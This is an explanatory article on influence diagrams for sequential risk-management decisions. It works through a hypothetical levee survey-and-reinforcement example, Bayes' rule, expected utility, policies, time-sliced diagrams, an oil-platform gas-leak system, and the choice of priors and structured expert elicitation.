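# Influence diagrams for sequential risk-management decisions, and how they are solved by sampling

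## Choosing protective actions one after another

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for the decision maker's choices, the uncertain quantities, and the resulting costs. Its arrows show what depends on what, and what the decision maker will know at each choice. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention to the mid-1970s. The diagrams belong to decision analysis, the study of how one person or organisation should choose under uncertainty. For a small diagram, a page of arithmetic is enough to find the best plan. For a large one, analysts often use sampling. A computer draws random values for the uncertain quantities thousands of times and averages the resulting costs.

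Protecting against a hazard usually involves more than one choice. For example, a water authority can inspect a levee (an earth bank that keeps a river off the land behind it) and then decide whether to reinforce it. The inspection results may determine whether reinforcement is worth the money.

### A levee that may be weak

In this hypothetical example, a levee is either weak or sound, and the authority responsible for it does not know which. The authority first decides whether to pay for a survey. If it does, it receives a report of "weak" or "sound", which is sometimes wrong. Either way, it then decides whether to reinforce the levee. After that, the levee either holds or breaches once. Costs are in millions of euros.

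| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability that the levee is weak | 0.2 |
| Cost of the survey | 0.2 |
| Probability of the report "weak" if the levee is weak | 0.9 |
| Probability of the report "weak" if the levee is sound | 0.1 |
| Cost of reinforcing | 3 |
| Cost of a breach | 100 |
| Probability of a breach if the levee is weak and left alone | 0.20 |
| Probability of a breach in every other case | 0.01 |

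"Every other case" covers a sound levee, reinforced or not, and a weak levee after reinforcement. So reinforcing makes a weak levee as safe as a sound one and does nothing at all for a sound one. (The figure 0.2 turns up three times in the table, with three unrelated meanings.)

### Degrees of belief

The 0.2 in the first row measures how confident the authority is that the levee is weak. It can't be a frequency, because this particular levee is already either weak or sound. This is the subjective reading of probability, which treats a probability as somebody's degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the usual way to measure such a belief, which is by a betting price. An authority with a belief of 0.2 would pay 20 cents for a ticket worth one euro if the levee is weak, and would sell the ticket at the same price.

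Prices like these must be consistent with each other. If someone prices the "weak" ticket at 20 cents and the "sound" ticket at 70, a trader can buy both for 90 cents and collect a euro whatever the state of the levee. Such arguments are the standard reason for holding that rational degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. Real people, however, may have no single price in mind or may refuse to bet.

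A prior is the probability someone assigns to an event, or to an uncertain number in a model, before new evidence arrives. The levee's prior is 0.2. Statisticians used to argue bitterly about such numbers. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, a memoir of the field, recalls colleagues at Columbia University who would allow only the probabilities of sample results given an assumed state of the world. In the levee example, they would have accepted the survey's 0.9 and 0.1 but rejected the 0.2. Raiffa came to find statistics with this restriction largely irrelevant to decisions. He and his associates collected judgmental probabilities from working experts, many of them design engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts were overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. When critics complained that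 nobody should rely on such inputs, the statistician Jimmie Savage answered, "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

That seems to justify using some prior, but it does not justify any particular one. A different first row in the table could change what the authority should do.

### Learning from a report

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of B. The survey's 0.9 is a conditional probability: the report "weak", given a weak levee. But an authority with a report in its hands needs the reverse, a weak levee given the report. Bayes' rule turns the one into the other. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E,

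$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)+P(\text{not }H)\,P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The numerator is the probability that H is true and E occurs. The denominator adds to this the probability that E occurs and H is false. The rule is useful for reasoning from effects to causes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* points out, people can often judge fairly easily how probable an effect is with and without its cause.

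A first example is breast cancer screening, with figures from *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*. Of the women screened, 1% have cancer. The mammogram is positive for 90% of women with cancer and for 9% of women without it. Of 1,000 women screened, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the other 990 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, or about 9%. A positive result is probably a false alarm, even though the test is fairly accurate, because the prior probability of cancer is so low.

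People are bad at working out what a positive test result means unless they get the information as counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 24 experienced physicians the prevalence of bowel cancer and the accuracy of a test for it as probabilities. The physicians' estimates of the chance that a patient with a positive result had the disease ranged from 1% to 99%, when the right answer was about 5%. Of another 24 physicians who received the same information as counts, 16 gave the right answer. In a chain of tests, the probability after the first test becomes the prior for the second. Counts may suit such a chain less well, so Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) tried a notation based on odds in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*.

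### Expected cost and expected utility

The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. If the authority knew that its levee was weak and left it alone, the expected cost of a breach would be 0.20 × 100 = 20.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the person choosing, and expected utility is its probability-weighted average. In *Decision Analysis Basics*, the engineer Richard de Neufville gives the example of a student deciding whether to wear a raincoat. Wearing the coat has a utility of 5 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry, while going without has a utility of −10 if it rains and 4 if it stays dry. With a 40% chance of rain, the coat has an expected utility of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2 = 0.8, and going without has −1.6. With a 10% chance, the coat drops to −1.3 and going without rises to 2.6. The two are equal when the chance of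 rain is 2/7, about 29%. Checking the forecast first therefore helps only if some forecast could move the chance of rain to the other side of 2/7 and change the student's choice. A forecast that raises the chance from 40% to 60% doesn't help, because the student would wear the coat either way.

The levee problem sets utility equal to minus the cost, so the action with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest expected cost. A 1% chance of losing 100 million euros then counts exactly as much as a certain loss of 1 million. People in a town that a flood would ruin might not consider the two equal. One remedy is to use a utility that falls faster than the cost rises. A more radical one is to stop averaging over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how to choose well,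 but one with serious challengers. In climate policy, some critics want something closer to a precautionary principle, which would err on the side of caution about catastrophes even when that lowers expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) reviews that debate and finds no agreed definition of the principle and no agreed replacement for the average.

### Policies and fixed combinations

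A fixed combination of actions is a list that the decision maker chooses in advance and carries out whatever happens. The levee problem has four: survey or no survey, each with or without reinforcement. A policy is a rule that specifies an action at every decision for every state of information that can arise there. The authority has six policies to choose from. In two of them, it skips the survey and either reinforces or doesn't. In the other four, it buys the survey and then reinforces always, never, only if the report is "weak", or only if the report is "sound".

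Four of the six policies are the fixed combinations. The other two react to the report, one of them in the wrong direction. An analyst who compares only fixed combinations will never find the survey worth buying, because in every fixed combination that includes it, the authority pays 0.2 for a report that doesn't change what it does.

The gain from reacting to an observation depends on the probabilities and utilities, and is sometimes slight. In an example from *Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009), a physician sees whether a patient has a certain symptom and then decides whether to treat for a disease with a prior probability of 10%. Outcomes have utilities between 0 and 10. The best policy is to treat only patients who show the symptom, which has an expected utility of 7.988. Shenoy's figures give 4.83 for treating everyone and 7.94 for treating no one. Observing the symptom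 is therefore worth about 0.05 to a physician who would otherwise treat nobody, and far more to one who would otherwise treat everybody.

The order of acting and learning matters for the same reason. If the levee authority reinforces first and surveys afterwards, the prices and the survey's accuracy stay the same, but the report arrives when there is nothing left to decide, so the 0.2 spent on it is wasted.

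*Value of information of combinations of proof loading and pore pressure monitoring* (van der Krogt, Klerk and colleagues, 2020) examines a more complex case, a Dutch river dike whose inner slope is less stable than required. The study assumes that reinforcement works begin after five years, so engineers have time to investigate the dike first. They can soak it from the crest to see whether the slope holds, a test known as proof loading. They can also monitor the water pressure inside the dike, but this is informative only if the river rises high enough during that time. Decision rules then specify a reinforcement design for each combination of results. The best strategy cut the total cost by 4.0 million euros, or 25%, compared with immediate conventional reinforcement.

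Proof loading is both a protective action and a way to learn about the dike. A heavier load gives more information if the dike survives, but it is also more likely to make the dike fail, and the owner would then have to repair it at once. The measures also interact. In some of the cases that van der Krogt and colleagues examined, a proof load made the monitoring afterwards more valuable, so valuing each measure alone and adding up the results would have given the wrong total.

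When we choose a policy, we assume that whoever makes the later decision will still want to do what the policy prescribes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory illustrates how this can fail with Ulysses, who knows that once he hears the sirens he will no longer want to sail home. Sailing past untied and continuing home looks like his best policy, but it isn't available to him, so he has himself tied to the mast. The assumption holds for the levee authority because its costs and aims stay the same from the first decision to the last.

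### The decision tree

The traditional picture of such a problem is a decision tree, which branches at every choice and every uncertain event. The levee tree starts with the decision whether to survey. The survey branch leads to a chance node for the report, which is either "weak" or "sound". After either report come the decision whether to reinforce the levee, a chance node for its true condition, and a chance node for whether it breaches. Each of these four nodes has two branches, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. The no-survey branch skips the report and adds 8 more, for a total of 24. Each path has its cost written at the end. For example, the path with a survey, a "weak" report, reinforcement, a weak levee and a breach costs 0.2 + 3 + 100 = 103.2. The paths with no survey, no reinforcement and no breach cost nothing.

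Except for the separate breach node, this is the four-move tree that Raiffa drew for his business students. The decision-maker chooses an experiment, sees its result, chooses a final act, and then finds out the truth. An analyst finds the best policy by working backwards from the right-hand end of the tree.

Quantities appear in the tree in the order the decision maker learns them. The levee is already weak or sound before the report arrives, but its condition appears after the report, near the right-hand end. The tree therefore needs the probability of each report, followed by the probability of weakness given that report. Neither is in the table, so the analyst must compute both with Bayes' rule before the tree is complete. Shenoy considers this a major drawback. In the physician's problem, computing these probabilities by brute force takes 30 of the solution's 59 arithmetic operations.

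Theտree's size is a worse problem. A full tree with n yes-or-no stages, counting both choices and chance events, has 2ⁿ paths. Ten stages give 1,024 paths, twenty give over a million, and fifty give about 10¹⁵, too many to draw or store. An authority that each year decides whether to survey a levee, reads the report, decides whether to reinforce the levee, and waits to see whether it breaches goes through four stages a year and passes ten in the third year. The number of possible policies grows even faster. A single decision made after five yes-or-no reports must cover 32 possible combinations of results, and there are 2³², or over four billion, ways to assign one of two actions to each combination.

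In a lecture at MIT, de Neufville compares the growth of a decision tree to the possible moves in chess and concludes that decision analysis is good for simple problems but too messy for complicated ones. That criticism seems fair for trees but too harsh for decision analysis as a whole. Van der Krogt and colleagues found a tree adequate for their three decisions and recommend influence diagrams for longer sequences. Much of a tree's size comes from repetition. An analyst who draws the levee tree has to enter breach probabilities at twelve nodes, although the problem contains only two different ones.

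## How the diagram represents actions, uncertainties and costs

In an influence diagram, the breach is one node, and the analyst enters its probabilities once. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of the Defense Intelligence Agency's information. The region had too many possible scenarios for a conventional tree. The original aim was a smaller tree that needed fewer probabilities, but the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers understand one another.

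*Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) presents the method as a description formal enough for a computer and simple enough for people without technical training. The text had circulated as a technical report since 1981, and Horvitz (2005) recalls in *From the Guest Editor* that readers had to hunt for copies until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005.

### Nodes and arrows

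A decision node represents a choice among actions, a chance node represents an uncertain quantity, and a value node represents a cost or a utility. An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node means that the probabilities at that node may depend on the state of the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a value node means that the cost or utility may depend on the state of the node at the tail. An arrow into a decision node, called an information arc, means that the decision maker will know the state of the node at the tail when making the choice. Lauritzen and Nilsson set out these conventions in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* and allow no arrow to leave a value node.

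The levee problem needs eight nodes and nine arrows.

| Node | Kind | Arrows from | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey? | Decision | None | None |
| Condition | Chance | None | Weak 0.2, sound 0.8 |
| Report | Chance | Survey?, Condition | With a survey, "weak" has probability 0.9 for a weak levee and 0.1 for a sound one; without a survey, "none" is certain |
| Reinforce? | Decision | Survey?, Report | None |
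| Breach | Chance | Condition, Reinforce? | 0.20 for a weak levee left alone, otherwise 0.01 |
| Survey cost | Value | Survey? | 0.2 with a survey |
| Reinforcement cost | Value | Reinforce? | 3 with reinforcement |
| Breach cost | Value | Breach | 100 with a breach |

The arrow from Condition to Report represents the survey's accuracy as a surveyor would state it, as the probability of each report given the condition. Unlike the tree, the diagram can therefore be completed without first applying Bayes' rule. Report also needs an arrow from Survey?, because there is no report unless the authority pays for a survey. Breach has arrows from Condition and Reinforce?, so it needs four rows of probabilities, one for each combination of condition and action. Each cost has a single arrow, from the decision or event that incurs it.

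The remaining two arrows are information arcs. The one from Report to Reinforce? means that the authority reads the report before it decides. The one from Survey? to Reinforce? means that it remembers whether it bought a survey. This second arc follows from no-forgetting, the assumption that the decision maker remembers everything it knew and did at earlier decisions. Analysts often leave such arcs out of the drawing to reduce clutter.

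Arrows into a decision show only what the decision maker will have observed before choosing. The diagram therefore has no arrow from Condition to Reinforce?, even though the levee's condition is the main reason for reinforcing it or not. Adding one would mean that the authority knows for certain whether its levee is weak when it decides. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, warns against reading the arrows into a decision as a list of what the choice "depends upon", or the diagram as a flow chart.

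No path of arrows may lead back to where it started. An arrow from Breach to Reinforce? would break this rule, because Reinforce? already points to Breach. The authority would then have to know whether the levee had breached before choosing an action that affects whether it breaches. Every joint probability distribution can be represented without cycles, so the rule doesn't exclude any of them.

### From the drawing to an expected cost

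Qi, Zhang and Poole (2013), in *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams*, define an influence diagram as a set of nodes, a set of arrows that form no directed cycle, a probability distribution for every chance node, and a value function for every value node. Each distribution is conditional on the node's parents, which are the nodes with arrows into it. Decision nodes have a list of possible actions but no probabilities until someone supplies a policy. For each decision node d, the policy δ has a part δ_d that equals 1 for the action it prescribes in a given state of information and 0 for every other action. The joint probability of a full set of states x is then a product with one factor for each chance node c and each decision node d:

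$$P_\delta(x)=\prod_{c}P(x_c\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(c)})\;\prod_{d}\delta_d(x_d\mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(d)})$$

Here pa(c) stands for the parents of c. The expected utility of the policy adds up the value nodes v for each set of states and weights the total by its probability:

$$EU(\delta)=\sum_x P_\delta(x)\sum_v U_v(x_{\mathrm{pa}(v)})$$

For the levee, with w for the condition, s for the survey decision, r for the report, a for the reinforcement decision and b for the breach, the product is

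$$P_\delta(w,s,r,a,b)=P(w)\,\delta_S(s)\,P(r\mid s,w)\,\delta_A(a\mid s,r)\,P(b\mid w,a)$$

One policy is to buy the survey and reinforce only if the report is "weak". Under this policy, the probability that the levee is weak, the report is "weak", the authority reinforces and the levee breaches anyway is 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.0018. This path in the tree costs 103.2.

Because the value nodes add up, the expected cost of the policy can be calculated one node at a time, without listing every path. The authority always pays 0.2 million euros for the survey. It pays 3 million for reinforcement whenever the report is "weak", which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The probability of a breach is 0.0018 for a weak levee that the survey detects, 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.004 for a weak levee that it misses, and 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for a sound levee. These sum to 0.0138. The expected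 cost is therefore 0.2 + 0.78 + 1.38 = 2.36 million euros.

Separate value nodes work only if total utility is the sum of their values. Suppose the authority adopts a utility that falls faster than the cost rises. The utility lost by spending 3 on reinforcement then depends on whether a breach costing 100 follows, so the two costs can't be given separate utilities and added. The analyst needs a single value node with arrows from Survey?, Reinforce? and Breach.

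### Missing arrows

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow only allows a direct dependence, since the numbers could still be the same in every row of the table, whereas omitting it excludes that dependence whatever the numbers are. The levee diagram has no arrow from Report to Breach, so once we know the levee's condition and whether the authority reinforced it, the report doesn't help further in predicting a breach. There is no arrow from Survey? to Condition because the diagram assumes that surveying the levee doesn't change its condition. The diagram also has no arrow from Condition to Breach cost, an assumption an engineer might dispute if weak levees tend to give way over a longer stretch and flood more land.

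According to Shachter, a mistake of this kind had cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on leases along the Gulf Coast by 1971. The accepted model of bidding for contracts, which dated from 1956, falsely assumed that once a company knew its own bid, its competitors' bids gave no further information about what the contract was worth. The assumption stayed hidden in the mathematics until Capen, Clapp and Campbell, who had been studying actual bids, pointed it out in 1971. In the corrected model, the value of the lease influences every company's bid, and the bids have no other connection unless the companies collude. A low bid from a rival is therefore evidence that the lease is worth less.

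Suppose a lease is worth 100, and each of three companies is equally likely to estimate its value at 50, 100 or 150. The highest estimate is 150 in 19 of the 27 possible combinations. If the highest estimate wins, the winner has usually overestimated. Economists call this the "winner's curse". In hindsight, Shachter finds it disturbing that the error lasted so long. A diagram would have shown the assumption as a gap, but someone would still have had to notice the gap and object to it.

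Two unrelated quantities with no arrow between them can become related when something else is observed. In another of Shachter's examples, a visitor to a friend's house starts sneezing and fears she has a cold. Then she notices scratches on the furniture. Her friend may have a cat, and she is allergic to cats, so a cold becomes less likely. Before she sneezed, learning about a cat would not have changed the probability that she had a cold.

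The 1981 report left part of this reasoning informal. Smith (1989), in *Influence Diagrams for Statistical Modelling*, made Howard and Matheson's results rigorous and more general, and showed how to read further independences from the graph. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, argues that the method had only a mild influence on early research into automated reasoning because it lacked formal foundations. In his view, graphical models are useful because people can specify the probabilities piece by piece, build the model systematically, see the independences explicitly, and compute answers efficiently. The first influence diagrams had no formal basis for any of this. Bayesian networks, which have chance nodes but no decisions or values, had these features by definition and became the focus of research instead. Pearl is the best-known developer of Bayesian networks, so he is not a neutral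 source. The founding paper was also hard to find, which probably limited the method's influence.

### What an action can change

Reinforcing the levee changes the probability of a breach and adds a cost. The survey adds a cost and otherwise changes only what the authority will know later. An evacuation plan would reduce the cost of a breach but not its probability, so the analyst would add a decision node with an arrow to Breach cost.

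Some actions do several of these things at once. Proof loading a Dutch dike, for example, would need one arrow to the test result and another to the dike's failure. Shachter gives a medical example in which a patient may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection that she is unlikely to survive without treatment. Doctors can take a biopsy of her brain tissue before they decide whether to give her the drug vidarabine, the standard therapy in this example. Both the biopsy and the drug can cause severe complications, so the biopsy decision needs an arrow to the complications as well as to the result. Without that arrow, the biopsy would look safer than it is.

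Once a diagram includes actions, its arrows have to follow cause and effect. Shachter illustrates this with a fuel tank and its gauge. As long as nobody interferes, an arrow from the tank to the gauge and an arrow from the gauge to the tank can represent the same probabilities. But if someone can move the needle by hand, the diagram with the arrow from gauge to tank wrongly implies that pushing the needle to "full" fills the tank. Jensen and Nielsen (2013), in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty*, give the same warning. If we reversed the arrow from Condition to Report and added the option of bribing the surveyor, the diagram would imply that a bribe could improve the levee's condition.

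Sometimes a chance node has to be split. Suppose the authority wants to know how much it should pay to find out in advance whether the levee will breach. It can't add an arrow from Breach to Reinforce?, because that would create a cycle. Shachter solves this by putting the diagram into canonical form. Two new chance nodes, which no decision affects, replace the uncertainty in Breach: whether the levee would breach if left alone, and whether it would breach if reinforced. These two nodes and the decision then fully determine Breach. The levee example gives the probability of a breach with and without reinforcement, but not how often a levee that would breach if left alone would also breach if reinforced. The value of advance knowledge depends on that missing probability, although the expected cost of a policy does not.

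### When there is no report

Unlike the tree, the diagram has one Report node for all cases, so the node needs a state even when the authority buys no survey. Analysts usually add an extra state, here "none", which has probability 1 without a survey and 0 with one.

Reinforce? has arrows from Survey?, which has two states, and Report, which has three, but only three of the six combinations can occur: no survey and no report, a survey with the report "weak", and a survey with the report "sound". A simple program would also choose an action for the impossible combinations, such as a report of "weak" without a survey. This gives 2 × 2⁶ = 128 policies, although the authority has only six distinct ones.

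Qi and colleagues examine a larger case, in which a buyer is considering a used car that may be a lemon. He can have a mechanic test the steering, the fuel and electrical systems, or the transmission, or skip testing. Only a transmission test can lead to a second test, of the differential. He then decides whether to buy the car, with or without a guarantee. In the diagram, this last decision has 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 states of information, but only 12 can arise. Qi and colleagues give each decision a function that lists the actions available in each state of information. They then generate a decision tree from the diagram and cut every branch with zero probability, so the computer never considers the other 84 states.

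Jensen and Nielsen accept the extra state for a single test, but find that it scales badly. If a doctor can run two tests in either order, only one, or neither, each test decision has to include both tests as options, and each result node has to include every result of both. The model also has to account for the doctor possibly repeating a test. One alternative they describe is an unconstrained influence diagram, which doesn't fix the order of the decisions in advance. Its solution includes a rule for which decision to take next.

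### Repeating the diagram over time

A breach may damage a levee, and a damaged levee is more likely to breach. With one node for Condition and one for Breach, these influences would form a cycle. Using a separate node for each period avoids this, as Shachter shows for prices and quantities in a market. The levee's condition in year 1 affects whether it breaches in year 1, which affects its condition in year 2.

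The analyst designs a slice of the diagram for one year and repeats it for each later year, with arrows from each slice to the next. With eight nodes a year, a ten-year diagram has 80 nodes, whereas a full decision tree would have about a trillion paths. If the levee ages the same way every year, the analyst can use one set of tables for every slice after the first.

Arrows that reach only the next slice represent the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the present condition. This assumption is crude when there are just two conditions, because a levee rebuilt last year would have the same prospects as one that has stood for fifty years without trouble. The analyst can fix this by adding the levee's age to each slice. Years can also be related through a shared unknown number, such as a yearly failure probability, which is drawn as a node with arrows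 into every slice.

### Remembering and forgetting

The authority sees only reports of the levee's condition, and these are sometimes wrong, so old reports remain useful evidence. It could safely ignore past reports and actions if it saw the true condition every year. Under the no-forgetting assumption, every decision has an information arc from each earlier report and each earlier action.

Lauritzen and Nilsson illustrate this with a fictitious pig breeder. Once a month for three months, a vet tests a pig for a disease and can then inject it with a drug that costs 100 Danish kroner. In the fourth month the breeder sells the pig, for an expected 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it isn't. The test is positive for 80% of diseased pigs and negative for 90% of healthy ones. At the third decision, a breeder with complete records knows three test results and two earlier treatment decisions,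 so a policy must cover 2⁵ = 32 possible histories. By the twelfth monthly visit, the number would exceed eight million.

In a second version of the story, the breeder keeps no records for individual pigs and knows only a pig's age and latest test result. Each decision then has two states of information, however many months go by. Lauritzen and Nilsson call this a limited-memory influence diagram. Its information arcs have to be complete, since the decision maker doesn't use an earlier report that has no arc to the decision. Limited memory may be a realistic assumption for a levee if one office commissions the surveys, another pays for the works, and the two share little information.

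Limited memory can also be a deliberate simplification. Jensen and Nielsen describe a diagram in which the last of four decisions comes after eleven observations and choices. If each has ten states, a full rule for that decision would need 10¹¹ entries, a problem they call "the curse of knowing that you shall not forget". If the decision maker remembers only one decision back, the eleven fall to five and the rule needs 100,000 entries. The resulting policy may be worse because it ignores useful information. The usual algorithms improve the rule for one decision at a time, and they don't always find even the best policy of this restricted kind. Jensen and Nielsen therefore use the shortened memory only to choose the next action. When the following decision arrives, they build a new diagram that includes everything the decision maker has learned by then.

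### A gas leak on an oil platform

An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed more than 160 people in 1988. It prompted a project, funded mainly by the European Community, to develop a computer system that would help operators respond to danger. *Normative Engineering Risk Management Systems* (Regan, 2013) describes the resulting design, which dates from 1993. Platforms already had a last resort, an emergency shutdown that cuts the flow from the reservoir. The new system was for less severe problems, where shutting down part of the platform might be enough.

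Regan's example is a leak in the module that compresses gas. The gas may be invisible and odourless, so operators have to infer from detectors and inspections whether there is no leak, a small one that is growing, or a complete break. They then choose how much to shut down. Shutting down more makes a fire less likely but is certain to lose more production.

The diagram has three slices, which show the leak when the alarm sounds, when the operators decide, and at a later time called the horizon. Between slices, a growing leak can become a complete break, and either kind can ignite. A more extensive shutdown lowers the probability of each of these changes. When the operators decide, they can see whether the gas is on fire but not how large the leak is. They can order more tests, but the leak may get worse while they wait.

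Regan fits all of this into one influence diagram but recommends solving it in parts. A Bayesian network estimates the present state of the leak, a Markov model projects it forward, and a smaller influence diagram compares the levels of shutdown. Regan uses a decision tree to choose the tests, since each result can lead to different further tests. In a single diagram, the analyst would have to repeat the whole Bayesian network for every sequence of tests.

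Analysing a longer horizon takes more computation while the gas is escaping, so Regan suggests starting with a short one. If that analysis recommends a full shutdown, the operators should act immediately. Otherwise, the system can look further ahead. The project aimed for a proof of concept, and its example is a simplified module. For a realistic platform, Regan expected the main difficulty to be the number of possible test sequences, which grows exponentially with their length.

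## Uncertain parameters, priors and utilities

Every number in the levee table is an estimate. For example, the table gives a weak levee a 0.20 probability of breaching if the authority leaves it alone, but an engineer might hesitate between 0.10 and 0.30. The analyst can turn an uncertain parameter like this into a chance node, give it a prior, and draw an arrow from it to every node whose probabilities or costs depend on it.

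Another levee has a yearly breach probability of either 0.005 or 0.045. The authority considers the two equally likely, and after any breach it restores the levee to its old state. In a ten-year diagram, a single node called Rate has arrows into the Breach node of all ten slices. Breaches in different years would be independent if the authority knew the rate, but because it doesn't, a breach in one year raises the probability of a breach in later years. The probability of a breach in the first year is 0.025, the average of the two rates. If a breach happens, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher rate from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a breach in the second year becomes 0.9 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.041. Since the levee has been restored, this probability rises only because the first breach is evidence that the levee had the higher rate from the start.

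Howard (1988) makes the same point about coins in *Uncertainty about Probability*. Unless someone is certain that a coin is fair, seeing a head must raise their probability of another head. His main example is nuclear power, where the failure of one plant can significantly raise the probability that a similar plant will fail.

If an analyst copies the Rate node into every slice along with the other nodes, each year has its own separate rate. The authority then learns nothing from experience, and the second year's probability stays at 0.025 whatever happened in the first.

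Engineers could estimate the breach rate more precisely by studying the levee, but even if they knew it exactly, whether the levee breaches in a given year would still be a matter of chance. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, call uncertainty about the rate epistemic and uncertainty about the breach itself aleatory. They find that probabilistic methods are the most common in risk management, but they also list alternatives for epistemic uncertainty, such as intervals and fuzzy sets (in which a statement can be partly true). An influence diagram uses probabilities for both kinds of uncertainty. This keeps the calculation simple, but the authority then needs a prior for the rate even when it has little evidence for one and people dispute every candidate.

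### Which distribution for which parameter

Most parameters can take any value in a range, although assuming only two possible values simplifies the arithmetic. The prior should at least rule out impossible values, such as a negative cost.

| Distribution | Possible values | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Beta | Between 0 and 1 | The probability of a yes-or-no event |
| Dirichlet | Several probabilities that add up to 1 | An event with more than two outcomes |
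| Gamma | Above 0 | Yearly rates, costs, durations |
| Lognormal | Above 0, with a long upper tail | Quantities uncertain by a factor of ten or so |
| Triangular | Between a chosen minimum and maximum | Rough judgments with little data |

The two numbers that define a beta or gamma distribution work like counts of earlier evidence. Course slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a gamma prior with the numbers 1.58 and 43.96 for the rate at which a reactor loses its outside power supply. This prior holds roughly as much information as 1.58 losses in 43.96 years of operation, and its mean is 0.036 losses a year. For the probability that equipment fails to start, the slides use a beta prior with the numbers 0.957 and 190, which has a mean of 0.005. If the equipment fails at the first attempt, the first number grows by 1 and the mean doubles to 0.010. If it instead starts successfully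 50 times in a row, the second number grows by 50 and the mean falls only to 0.004.

A gamma distribution for a cost with mean m and standard error s has shape m²/s² and scale s²/m. *Cell-Free DNA at Diagnosis for Stage IV Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* uses this method for costs and times, with a standard error of 10% of the mean. For a reinforcement that costs 3 million euros on average, the same 10% would give a shape of 100 and a scale of 0.03 million euros.

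Suppose a yearly breach probability has a lognormal prior, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. If the prior has a median of 0.01 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.1, its mean is about 0.027, because the few high values pull the average up. Howard showed that the mean is the probability to use for a single event, and that using the median, as some analysts had suggested, is inconsistent. In this example, the median would understate the expected cost by more than half.

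A triangular distribution requires only a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum, and its mean is the average of the three. A reinforcement that will most likely cost 2.5, but could cost anything from 2 to 4.5, has a mean cost of 3, so budgeting 2.5 would be too optimistic. The distribution also gives no probability to costs above 4.5, which is a risky assumption because the ranges people estimate are usually too narrow.

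### Asking experts

Where data are missing, analysts have to get their distributions from experts. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. The interviewer can divide the range of possible values into intervals and ask how probable each one is, for example by having the expert distribute chips among bins. Alternatively, the interviewer can fix a probability and ask for the corresponding value, such as the cost that has a 5% chance of being exceeded. The chip method is often easier for people without statistical training.

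Experts predictably judge an event more probable if they can easily recall an example, and they stay too close to the first number that comes up. The protocols that Soares and colleagues compare therefore ask for the upper and lower limits first. An expert may also want a particular answer, like a contractor who hopes to reinforce the levee. The overconfidence that Raiffa found in his experts is common in business too. McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, complain that companies justify investments with twenty-year projections that contain no uncertainty.

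With several experts, the simplest method is a weighted average of their distributions:

$$p(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(\theta)$$

Here θ is the parameter, pᵢ is expert i's distribution, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. If one engineer is certain that the yearly breach probability is 0.005 and another is certain that it is 0.045, equal weights give the prior of the Rate node. Averaging the two numbers instead would remove the disagreement and give 0.025, which neither engineer believes.

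Some protocols are designed to bring experts to agreement. In the Sheffield framework, experts give separate judgments and then discuss them with a facilitator until they settle on one distribution. In the Delphi method, experts revise their answers over several rounds, without meeting, after seeing a summary of the group's answers. Soares and colleagues warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution artificially narrow.

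Roger Cooke's classical model weights the experts by their performance, without having them discuss their judgments. Each expert also answers test questions from the field whose answers the analysts already know. Experts get more weight if their probabilities match how often they are right and if their ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Good test questions can be hard to find, and an expert who does well on them may still be biased about the question that matters.

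The test results are a strong reason not to trust an expert's confidence without checking it. *Expert Elicitation* covers 33 applications of the model between 2006 and 2015, in which fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one of the 33. That comparison is biased in their favor because it uses the same questions that determined the weights. A true test would require answers to the questions the experts were hired for. Those answers are rarely available, so researchers set the weights with some of the test questions and check them on the rest.

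Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, used data on 530 experts and 580 test questions and found that combining whole distributions gives better forecasts than combining the experts' medians. In an earlier version, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), the improvement over a plain average of medians was 29% for equally weighted distributions and 58% for performance-weighted ones. Much of the gain therefore came from keeping the experts' uncertainty.

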